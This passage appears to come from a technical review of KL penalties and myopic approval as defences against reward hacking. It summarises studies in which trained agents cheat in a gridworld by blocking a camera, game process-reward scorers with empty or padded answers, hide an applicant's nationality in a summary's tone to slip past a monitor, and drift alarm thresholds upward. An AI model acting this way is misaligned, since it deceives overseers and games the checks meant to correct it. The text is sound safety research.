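For a learned approver, this gives a rough way to set a divergence limit from the amount of training data. It is hard to apply to an agent because $p$ depends on how much a comparison in one situation reveals about actions in another, which nobody can determine directly from the data.

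### Penalizing the gradient instead

Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty can do more than reproduce the effect of early stopping. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm, a standard dataset, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences. For every method, they tuned the penalty strength and stopped training early based on the win rate during training. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

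| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Early stopping with the KL penalty did 4 to 9 points better than early stopping alone. If Gao and colleagues' finding had held here, the penalty would have added almost nothing, because runs with and without it would have passed through the same gold scores. The two studies used different models, algorithms and reward models, and Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty for each model size, so the studies may disagree because of the settings Gao and colleagues warned about. The comparison would also count an answer that exploited GPT-4.1-Nano's mistakes as a success, since that model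 both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

The gradient penalty did best at every size. With this penalty, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)] - \gamma\,\left\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)]\right\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. The gradient is taken with respect to the network's parameters. If a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot, the gradient is large, so the penalty steers training towards regions where the reward is flat.

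Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model is more accurate in flat regions, where similar actions get similar scores. If real quality changes smoothly between actions and the reward model gives two nearly identical actions very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. They prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the larger the reward model's error on that policy's actions must be. A policy on a narrow peak of the reward produces them often. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it only suggests what to expect from a language model, which chooses between discrete tokens.

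Computing the penalty exactly would take a lot of computation, so the researchers approximate it by computing the gradient at the current parameters and again after a small step along the gradient, then comparing the results. In their mathematics experiments, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

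The method was most useful with inaccurate reward models. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three starting models and reward models. The gradient penalty clearly beat the KL penalty when the reward model was weak, while reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. This is encouraging for training on approval from an approver that makes mistakes.

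Still, unlike the KL penalty, the gradient penalty gives no bound on average error. The KL penalty's bound holds for any exploit whose errors fall within a known range, whatever the shape of the reward around it, while the gradient penalty depends on exploits being narrow peaks in the reward. These comparisons replaced the KL penalty with the gradient penalty, so they don't show whether using both would work better.

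### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

All of these experiments train or select single answers to prompts. Heath tested approval over several actions in the Camera Dropbox gridworld, where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. The original MONA experiments used an exact calculation of each action's usefulness for the intended task. Heath replaced this "oracle" with learned approval.

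He trained two classifiers on examples of situations and actions. One predicted the probability that the agent would go on to behave as intended, and the other the probability that it would cheat. An action's approval score was the first probability minus the second. The scores therefore lie between $-1$ and 1, so they cannot have heavy tails, though they can still be wrong.

| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
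|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with oracle approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are results that the original MONA team released from runs of about a million training steps. Heath's own runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, and the best one lasted 1,536. Most settings had only one run. He attributes the low rate of intended behaviour to too little training, and notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training could produce a competent, honest agent or one that exploits the classifiers.

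The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and no evidence about KL penalties, because Heath doesn't mention any in his description of the training. Anyone who added one would have to account for how his program rescales rewards during training.

None of the experiments described here varies $\beta$ for an agent that takes several actions and learns from approval of each one. Heath's setup could be adapted to test this, but the agent would have to start from a policy that already solves the task reasonably well and train for long enough to find flaws in the classifiers. Comparing the learned approval with the oracle's at each value of $\beta$ would show how much of the gain came from approver error.

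## Exploits within one action that the penalty leaves open

The bound on approver error counts every nat of divergence equally, whether it comes from a new writing style or a disastrous command. Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from the reference policy has no direct connection to danger. Nor is there a direct connection between how surprising an action is and how hard it is to supervise.

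### The same gain in approval at two prices

Suppose an agent writes a short report on a change to a website, then a command that installs the change. The report has 20 places where a contraction would fit, and the reference policy uses a contraction at each place with probability 0.5, independently. The command should install the change on the test server, but the reference policy names the live server 5 percent of the time.

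Now suppose the approver makes two mistakes. It gives an extra 0.3 to a report that uses contractions everywhere, and an extra 0.3 to a command that names the live server. At $\beta = 0.1$, each change multiplies the odds by $e^3 \approx 20$:

| Change | Reference probability | KL if the agent always makes it (nats) | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions in all 20 places | about 1 in 1 million | 13.9 | about 1 in 52,000 |
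| Live server in place of test server | 5% | 3.0 | 51% |

The penalty almost completely blocks the harmless change, a report with 20 contractions, but lets the harmful one through about half the time. The reference policy would use that many contractions only once in a million attempts, even though they would surprise nobody. KL divergence measures how unlikely the exact words are under the reference policy, which can differ greatly from how unusual the plan behind them is.

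How easily a reviewer can spot an error is also separate from how likely the reference policy is to make it. A reviewer would immediately notice an invented HTML tag, which the reference policy almost never writes, but could easily miss a "less than" sign that should be "less than or equal to", a mistake the reference policy may make quite often.

Low probability under the reference policy is still indirectly connected to danger. A learned approver is usually least accurate on outputs unlike those it trained on, and Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in real quality to such outputs. If developers have already trained the model to avoid some harmful action, the action's low reference probability is also evidence that it is dangerous. The penalty therefore defends reasonably well against strange outputs that fool the approver, but poorly against ordinary-looking ones.

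### Exploits that are already habits

Flattery is an exploit that looks ordinary and takes only one action. Farquhar and colleagues don't measure how often a model flatters before it is trained on approval, but a model that learned from human writing probably does so fairly often.

Suppose the reference policy flatters the user in 30 percent of its answers, and the approver scores these answers 0.9 and honest ones 0.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy flatters 76 percent of the time and diverges from the reference by only 0.45 nats. If the reference policy flattered in 0.01 percent of its answers, the same scores and $\beta$ would raise the rate only to 0.07 percent.

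A quantilizer does even worse here. Flattering answers make up the top 30 percent of the reference policy's choices, so a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent flatters every time. Farquhar and colleagues raise a related objection, that it is hard to choose the right distribution for a quantilizer to sample from.

The penalty also slows the removal of a bad habit, as it would have in Camera Dropbox. If the developers correct the approver so that it scores honest answers 0.05 higher than flattering ones, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ still flatters 21 percent of the time. Without a penalty, the rate would fall to zero.

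The prompt matters too, because it changes what the reference policy does. The bad-programmer prompt in the MONA programming task asked for an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues believe this subtly affected exploration and learning, because earlier fine-tuning had done less to shape the model's behavior under such instructions. A KL penalty computed with the same prompt would have lowered the model's reward for writing correct code.

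### A monitor with the wrong sign

An accident in the loan experiment shows how strongly habits can influence what a model learns in training. A frozen language model rated every summary from 0 to 10 for how much it discussed the applicant's nationality, and the training program turned the rating into a penalty of up to 1.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so an agent could earn a reward of up to 1 for openly using nationality in its summary, as much as it earned for a correct loan decision. The agent still didn't mention nationality. It kept conveying nationality through the summary's tone, as it had when the monitor worked properly.

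Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. It may therefore have had few chances to discover the reward. Its summaries varied more naturally in tone, which gave training something to reinforce.

The KL-regularized optimum can't easily explain the agent's restraint. If the reference policy named the nationality in 1 of every 1,000 summaries and naming it added 1 to the reward, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would name it 96 percent of the time. The restraint more likely came from limited search.

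The accidental run used ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers don't give figures for it or say what a MONA agent did with the reversed sign. The result is still relevant to approval of single actions because the reversed monitor rewarded the summary directly. It suggests that a habit can keep an agent from one exploit but still let it find another that fits its usual style.

### Exploits of models that score reasoning steps

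*Process reward models* score each step of a model's reasoning, usually in mathematics, so they resemble an approver who judges actions one at a time. But the model writes its whole solution before it gets any response, so the solution is one action and the steps are parts of it. The training methods also let scores for later steps affect how earlier steps are trained, so this would not be myopic approval if each step counted as an action.

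In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models on such scores with a KL coefficient of 0.001. They compared two ways of crediting each step. The usual method credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Their alternative gives the lowest score to the step that received it and to every earlier step, and gives later steps no credit.

For example, suppose a solution has three planning steps that score 0.4 each, followed by two incorrect calculations that score −0.2 and −0.3. Summing gives the five steps values of 0.7, 0.3, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3, so training reinforces the early planning and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Under the alternative, all five steps get −0.3.

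Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits:

| What the model learned to write | KL coefficient | Scores that affected each step |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with no solution | 0.001 | The sum of its own and all later scores |
| The whole solution as one very long step | 0.001 | The worst score, less an average for every remaining step |
| "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing | 0.001 | The worst score |

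The model that wrote only plans had learned a pattern that the scorer rated highly. With summed scores, training collapsed at about step 25. By step 80, the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent.

Myopic approval, which trains the agent on each step's own score, might not prevent the agent from planning repeatedly instead of calculating. If another plan scores 0.4 and a risky calculation scores less on average, the agent would still keep planning. To prevent this, the approver would have to look ahead and recognize that a fourth plan adds nothing, which the non-myopic part of MONA's approval should do.

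The model wrote the very long step because of how the training program compared solutions. The program subtracted an average score for every remaining step, so solutions with more steps lost more. If the average was 0.05, a ten-step solution lost 0.5 and a one-step solution lost 0.05. The program recognized steps by the blank lines between them, so the model learned to stop writing blank lines. Under myopic approval, these subtractions would not accumulate. But the exploit still shows the danger of letting an agent decide where a step ends, since it can combine several steps into one that is harder to judge.

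The empty answers come closest to an exploit of single-action approval. The scorer rates each step from the solution up to that point, with no information about whether anything follows. It gave "Thank you" a high score because its input didn't show that the solution was already over. This happened in every run that relied on the scorer alone, at about training step 270 in the example that Cheng and colleagues plot.

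A polite non-answer has an extra advantage under a credit rule that reduces the credit for an honest first step when a later step goes wrong. Under myopic approval, training would make the non-answer more common only if the approver scored it above an honest first step.

None of this says much about stronger penalties. At a coefficient of 0.001, a lead of 0.1 in the score outweighs 100 nats. If the starting model answers a mathematics problem with "Thank you" once in a million attempts, always doing so takes 13.8 nats. That would cost 0.014 at this coefficient, compared with 1.38 at $\beta = 0.1$. (This assumes that the program adds up the penalty over all the tokens. Averaging would make it weaker still.)

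Cheng and colleagues' main remedy was to supply known answers for a tenth of the problems and reward the model for matching them. With this remedy, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average benchmark score after training rose from 49.3 to 53.3 percent. In a test with doubled step scores, training still collapsed. The model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and its accuracy fell sharply within five updates.

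The researchers then tried giving no reward to repetitive solutions. The model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed. Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller would have been too slow to help, because it can raise $\beta$ by only about 10 percent in five updates.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also used a coefficient of 0.001 in *ScalePRM*. Their scorer is a language model that writes out a verdict on each step and on the whole solution, and they report that models exploited this scorer during training. They tested four reward formulas, none of which rewards each step only for its own score. One adds up step scores from the current step to the end, while the other three start from a single score for the whole solution.

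One of these formulas is easy to exploit in principle. It gives 40 percent of the reward for the share of steps that the scorer marks correct, and 60 percent for the verdict on the solution. A wrong solution with three correct steps out of four gets $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.30$. If the model adds 16 trivial but correct steps, the share rises to 19 out of 20 and the reward to 0.38. Even if the padding adds 30 nats, the penalty is 0.03, which is less than the 0.08 gain in reward.

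Merging steps can also help a model if the scorer misses a mistake in a long step that it would have caught in a short one. For the main results, Rahman and colleagues used only the verdict on the whole solution, so adding correct steps didn't directly raise the reward.

### Why an imitator leaves room for exploits

So far the problem has been a reference policy with bad habits, or a very weak penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a penalty can fail even when the reference policy is an excellent imitation of people who would never use the exploit. Their argument has six premises:

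1. The reference policy imitates people who can be trusted to avoid certain bad outcomes.
2. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything those people would refuse to do, so it leaves some probability on such behaviour.
3. An optimizer can make this behaviour common at a modest cost in KL divergence.
4. Some behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is simple, meaning that a short program can produce it.
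5. A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations.
6. When the reward is flawed, behaviour that earns nearly the maximum is likely to be bad.

If all six hold, the agent can stay close to the imitator and still do something that the people would never do.

Part of the difficulty is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the people from the imitator small, but safety depends on the divergence of the agent from the people. Suppose the people never take a harmful action and the imitator takes it 1 percent of the time. The divergence of the people from the imitator is then 0.010 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

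Cohen and colleagues prove that *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is worse than KL divergence, and they don't conclude that developers should switch to another distance. A limit of 0.05 on total variation distance would let an agent take a disastrous action 5 percent of the time, even if the reference policy never took it. A limit on KL divergence would rule that action out, but only if the reference policy gave it a probability of zero, which a careful imitator seldom does for any action.

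### The main theorem

Cohen and colleagues make the argument exact with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized prediction method that no computer can fully carry out. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could have produced the data. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that predict the data badly then lose weight.

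Suppose something happens for the first time, such as the agent taking its millionth action. Call this event $E$. For each program in the mixture, there is another that behaves identically until $E$ and then searches for actions that earn a high reward. The extra instructions take at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and $U$ is the reward the agent is trying to maximize. The target $v$ can be any value below the best one achievable. The third term is the length needed to specify this target multiplied by $\xi$, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search.

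The modified programs start with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Since they made the same predictions as the originals until $E$, no earlier data could reduce their share. Once $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy $\pi_v$ gives it. Taking logarithms gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_v \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \Delta \log 2 \text{ nats}.$$

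(The theorem as printed divides by $\log 2$, which gives a looser limit.)

The limit applies to the total over all the agent's remaining actions, however many there are. If $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits, the agent could switch to seeking reward for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of at most 693 nats. Over 100,000 actions, that would average at most about 0.007 nats per action.

Neither the people's own behaviour nor the amount of training data appears in the limit. As the data grows, simple events that haven't happened yet become harder to find, but only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

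The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator, but a particular training run may not find it. Language models also only loosely resemble Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in a real language model.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In one experiment, an agent was trained to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without chat training, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. A small model rated how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the agent maximized the sum of its rewards.

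The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty on each token. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised the coefficient enough to stop this, the agent learned nothing. They then switched to a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and built the limit into the network, which set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token.

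With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student usually replied with an empty message too, so each exchange was short and earned 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the reference policy assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing used very little of the budget. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same strategy but couldn't produce empty messages as reliably.

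GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often, in percent, it chose the first teacher in each pair:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference policy | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 nats against the reference policy | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 | 14.3 |

A KL budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates humans. Their doubt is a judgement about Mixtral's training data, which they didn't inspect. Blank forms and unfinished transcripts could make empty turns more common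 than they suppose.

Retraining the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The agents would have appeared safer to developers who looked only at the divergence per token.

The experiment supports the premises about leftover probability and the small KL penalty for exploiting it, at least for simple behaviour. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test whether high-reward behaviour is generally simple. Silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns, and it happened to earn a high reward here. They also had to discard one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

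### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator, which averages over its models of the people it imitates, with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the models with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it.

For example, suppose two models of a careful engineer remain, with weights of 60 and 40 percent:

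| Action | First model | Second model | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 80% | 70% | 76% | 70% |
| Restart the server | 20% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Delete the logs | 0% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

The ordinary imitator assigns an 8 percent probability to deleting the logs, which an optimizer could exploit, while the pessimistic imitator assigns it zero. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities for the three actions add up to 80 percent, and in the remaining 20 percent of cases it asks a person what to do.

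If the correct model of the people is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second and rules out any action the people never take.

The guarantee depends on keeping enough models. The rule keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the more probable ones. For the rule to keep the correct model at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\alpha$ must be below $\delta$ times that model's starting weight. If the starting weight was one in a million and $\delta$ is 1 percent, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100 million. The imitator then has to take many improbable models into account, and their disagreements lead to more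 requests for help.

In earlier work, Cohen and two co-authors proved that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite. Requests therefore become rare in the long run, but there can still be many. If the probability at step $t$ were $t^{-0.4}$, the sum of cubes would be finite, yet the agent would ask about 6,600 times in its first million actions.

Nobody can run this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues consider it an open question how to approximate it efficiently. A group of separately trained models might be a step towards an approximation, but the researchers hesitate to recommend using one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might miss an important possibility. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit how far the agent surpasses people. The method also removes only exploits that the trusted people never use, so if they sometimes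 flatter, the pessimistic imitator may too.

### Which premises hold for one approved action

The premise about leftover probability holds for single actions, because a language model gives at least some probability to nearly every possible message, and approval training can raise the probability of any of them. It is more doubtful that the reference policy imitates trustworthy people, since most language models learn from whatever people have written.

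The claim that exploits incur only a small KL penalty is weaker when training uses approval of single actions, because only the action's own approval can offset its penalty. If the reference policy takes an action once in a billion attempts, always taking it gives a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, which is a penalty of 2.07 in units of approval at $\beta = 0.1$. Approval ranges from 0 to 1, so one action can't gain that much, and the optimal policy takes this one less than once in 45,000 attempts. Under full-horizon training, the same action could be worthwhile if it raised approval by 0.1 in each of 30 later actions.

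The silent teacher depended on reward accumulating over many exchanges. Silence earned only a neutral rating, but it made room for more exchanges. An agent trained on each message separately would gain nothing from sending more of them, so it would choose silence only if an empty message scored better than the alternatives. The reward also came from the student's actual reply, which an approver would not see.

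This protection depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a switch that adds 693 nats of KL divergence would lower the objective by 69, far more than one action could gain in approval. At 0.001, the value used in the two mathematics studies, the penalty would be only 0.69. An exploit that raised approval from 0.1 to 0.9 would outweigh this penalty, despite the large departure from the reference policy.

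A long action also allows the penalty to be spread over its tokens. Suppose an agent discovers that repeating one line fools the approver. The first repetition might add 8 nats to the penalty, the next 3 and the one after that 1. By then the reference policy gives another repetition a high probability, so each further one might add only 0.01. An action with 500 repetitions would have a total penalty of about 17 nats, most of it from the first three. Shorter actions leave less room for such patterns but don't remove the problem.

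It is unclear whether the most approved action is usually simple. Empty answers, repeated text and the strings of brackets that fooled Ackermann and colleagues' judge are all simple. But a misleading argument written for a particular approver may be complicated, and Solomonoff induction gives no reason to expect a careful imitator to favour it.

Myopic training also changes the danger of nearly maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues worry most about an agent that takes control of its own reward and keeps it at the maximum from then on. Myopic training removes the incentive to do this. A high score for one action can still be a bad sign if the approver makes mistakes, but the harm need not involve a plan to gain control.

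Finally, an agent with a lifetime KL budget can save it by imitating the reference policy until an unfamiliar situation arises. Myopic training doesn't reward waiting for such situations or steering towards them, but the agent will still encounter some. In those situations, the reference policy's predictions of what a trusted person would do are less certain, and the approver has fewer similar cases to judge by.

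## Small departures that add up over many actions

An agent can depart from the reference policy many times in a long episode. A departure too small to matter once can matter a great deal after fifty repetitions, even if the agent only ever considers its current action.

### Fifty chances to take a risk

The divergences of actions add up over an episode, much as those of tokens add up within an action, because the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel:

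$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_i)\big)\right].$$

The average is taken over the situations the trained agent reaches. If a developer allows $d$ nats of divergence per action, an episode of $T$ actions can diverge from the reference policy by up to $Td$ nats.

Suppose an agent maintains a database, and under the reference policy each action has a 1 percent chance of changing the data without a backup. The approver slightly overrates this shortcut because it looks efficient, and training raises its probability to 5 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$, an approval lead of 0.165 is enough to cause this increase.

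| | Reference policy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shortcut at each action | 1% | 5% |
| Average number in 50 actions | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one in 50 actions | 39% | 92% |
| KL divergence for one action (nats) | 0 | 0.041 |
| KL divergence for 50 independent actions (nats) | 0 | 2.06 |

By the earlier bound on average error, the probability of any event can rise by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. This limit is 14 percentage points for one action here, but over 100 for the whole episode, where it therefore doesn't restrict the probability at all.

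How much this matters depends on whether the damage can be undone. If a colleague can restore the data, the agent causes about two extra repairs per episode. The 92 percent is the relevant figure if one bad change destroys the database.

### Drift without a plan

Each of the database agent's shortcuts becomes more likely because the same approver makes the same mistake every time. The agent doesn't coordinate these shortcuts, so they can add up even though myopic training removes the reward for coordinating actions.

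A planner aiming for just one shortcut per episode could raise the chance of at least one from 39 to 92 percent with only 0.62 nats of divergence, by returning to the reference policy's behaviour once the shortcut had happened. The uncoordinated agent uses more than three times as much, so a developer who tracks the episode's total is more likely to notice it.

Approver errors can cause trouble even when they average to zero. If the approver overrates the shortcut by 0.165 in half the situations and underrates it by 0.165 in the other half, the shortcut's probability rises to 5 percent in the first half but falls only to 0.2 percent in the second. The chance that the agent takes the shortcut at least once in 50 actions is then 74 percent.

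Consistent errors are worse when each action builds on the last. An agent might adjust the threshold at which a monitoring system raises an alarm, moving it one notch up or down each time. The reference policy moves it up or down equally often, but the approver prefers fewer alarms and scores an upward move 0.02 higher than a downward one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent moves up 55 percent of the time, with a divergence of 0.005 nats per action. After 1,000 actions, the threshold is about 100 notches higher on average. The reference policy would end up that high in fewer than one episode in 1,000.

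No single adjustment here is an obvious mistake, so an approver who looked only at the latest change would have no reason to object. Comparing the threshold with its original value could stop the drift, because the approver would then give upward moves lower scores as the threshold rose.

Early departures also change the situations in which later actions take place. Ren and colleagues prove a bound on how much this can spoil a prediction of a new policy's success, if the prediction uses situations from the old policy. With $n$ actions and a success score between 0 and 1, the predicted improvement could be too high by up to

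$$2n(n-1)\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions in one situation. A change of 4 percentage points, as in the database example, gives 0.064 for five actions and 7.84 for fifty. The second figure leaves no guarantee at all. The bound grows with the square of the episode's length because there are more chances to depart and more later actions for each departure to affect. It describes the worst case, and many tasks are more forgiving.

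### Plausible actions in unlikely episodes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared actions and whole episodes in trained language-model agents, mainly Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks included revising programs after failed tests, calling tools, querying databases, crossing a gridworld and working in a computer terminal. Training rewarded success on the whole task, not myopic approval, and included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

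On Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, Zhu and colleagues measured how unlikely each action was under the original model, using its negative log-probability. The average was 12.20 nats for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the original model's, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. (They call this a per-token measure, but their formula adds up the tokens of the action, and 12 nats for every token would be implausibly high.) They conclude that the trained agent's single actions remained plausible under the original model.

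The departures were large over whole episodes. For each successful episode, the researchers took the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained agent to its probability under the original model. This log ratio reached about 228 nats for the trained agent's episodes and 26 for the original model's own. Among episodes of similar length, the gap between the two groups was 186 nats on Terminal-Bench and 806 on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark.

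Part of the explanation is that an agent can choose actions that are plausible under the original model and still follow a different policy. If the original model chooses evenly among 1,000 equivalent commands, each has a negative log-probability of 6.9 nats. An agent that always picks the same command scores the same on this measure as the original model, but diverges from it by 6.9 nats. Over 33 such choices, the divergence adds up to 228 nats, and all of the choices could be harmless. The episode measure also includes the agent's reasoning, which the action measure leaves out, so some of the shift may be in that reasoning.

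The 228 nats are also an imperfect estimate of the episode's KL divergence. They cover only successful episodes, and the 26 nats for the original model suggest a problem with the sampling. If the researchers had sampled exactly from the probabilities they scored, the average for the original model's successes could not exceed the log of the trained model's success rate divided by the original's, so even a tenfold improvement would allow only 2.3 nats. The paper's evaluations used a sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours a model's most probable tokens and could have inflated both figures. The shift between the two policies is probably still large, but its size is uncertain.

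The penalty did little to prevent it. At a coefficient of 0.001, even a KL divergence of 228 nats would subtract only 0.23 from the reward of 1 for success.

Zhu and colleagues also compared single actions taken in the same situations. The trained 4-billion-parameter agent's action was better than the original model's in only 47 percent of programming situations and 43 percent of gridworld situations, but in about two thirds of situations that followed an error. Rewarding whole episodes had mostly taught the agent to recover from errors. Myopic training reinforces each action for its own score, so it might not produce the same pattern. But the study shows that a reviewer who checks actions one at a time can miss a large change in whole episodes.

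One of their side experiments was closer to training on approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored each action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out, based partly on how much the action was likely to help finish the task. The researchers found that even a judge this strong could not supervise the agent well consistently, particularly for tool use.

### Penalizing the situations an agent reaches

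In the alarm example, every action stays close to the reference policy, but the threshold ends up far from where that policy would leave it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing that cumulative drift directly. They use the *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the share of time a policy spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$.

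One example is a simulated insulin pump. The true goal is the patient's health, but the training reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the reference while giving slightly less insulin at every step, yet the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

There is a proof that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy in every environment. The counterexample includes a good situation that the agent can leave but never re-enter. With a discount of 0.99, a reference policy that leaves with probability 1 percent at each step spends about half its discounted time in the good situation and the rest in the bad one that follows. A policy that leaves with probability 2 percent diverges from the reference by only 0.004 nats at each step in the good situation, but it spends only about a third of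 its discounted time there. If the training reward mistakenly favours the bad situation, this policy can score better than the reference even after the penalty.

A penalty on occupancy does come with a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over the situations and actions of the reference policy. Let $G$ be the policy's gain in training reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations under that policy. The gain in true reward, measured in the same way, is then at least

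$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right), \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\right] - 1.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence*. With a correlation of 0.8, a gain of one standard deviation in training reward guarantees a gain of at least 0.19 standard deviations in true reward if the divergence is 2. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to $-0.25$, so the policy could be worse than the reference. The guarantee also requires that the agent only do things the reference policy sometimes does.

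Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of probabilities, while KL divergence averages its logarithm, so chi-squared penalises rare behaviour far more heavily. If training makes a 1-in-100 action certain, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 99. For a 1-in-a-million action, KL triples to 13.8 nats, while chi-squared rises to about a million.

If a language-model agent's situation is defined as the full transcript so far, only one sequence of actions and responses leads to each situation, so the occupancy version of the KL penalty equals the discounted sum of the action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for predictable environments. It also holds for random responses if the transcript records them, because the probabilities of those responses cancel.

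Penalizing changes in occupancy (how often the agent reaches each situation) differs more usefully from penalizing changes in single actions when each situation is defined by a short summary that many transcripts share, such as the alarm threshold or the agent's access rights. A harmless change of wording then isn't penalized, but the developer has to know in advance what the summary should include.

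### What the occupancy experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks where an agent can exploit the training reward. In the traffic simulation, the training reward is average speed, and an unpenalized agent blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

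| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
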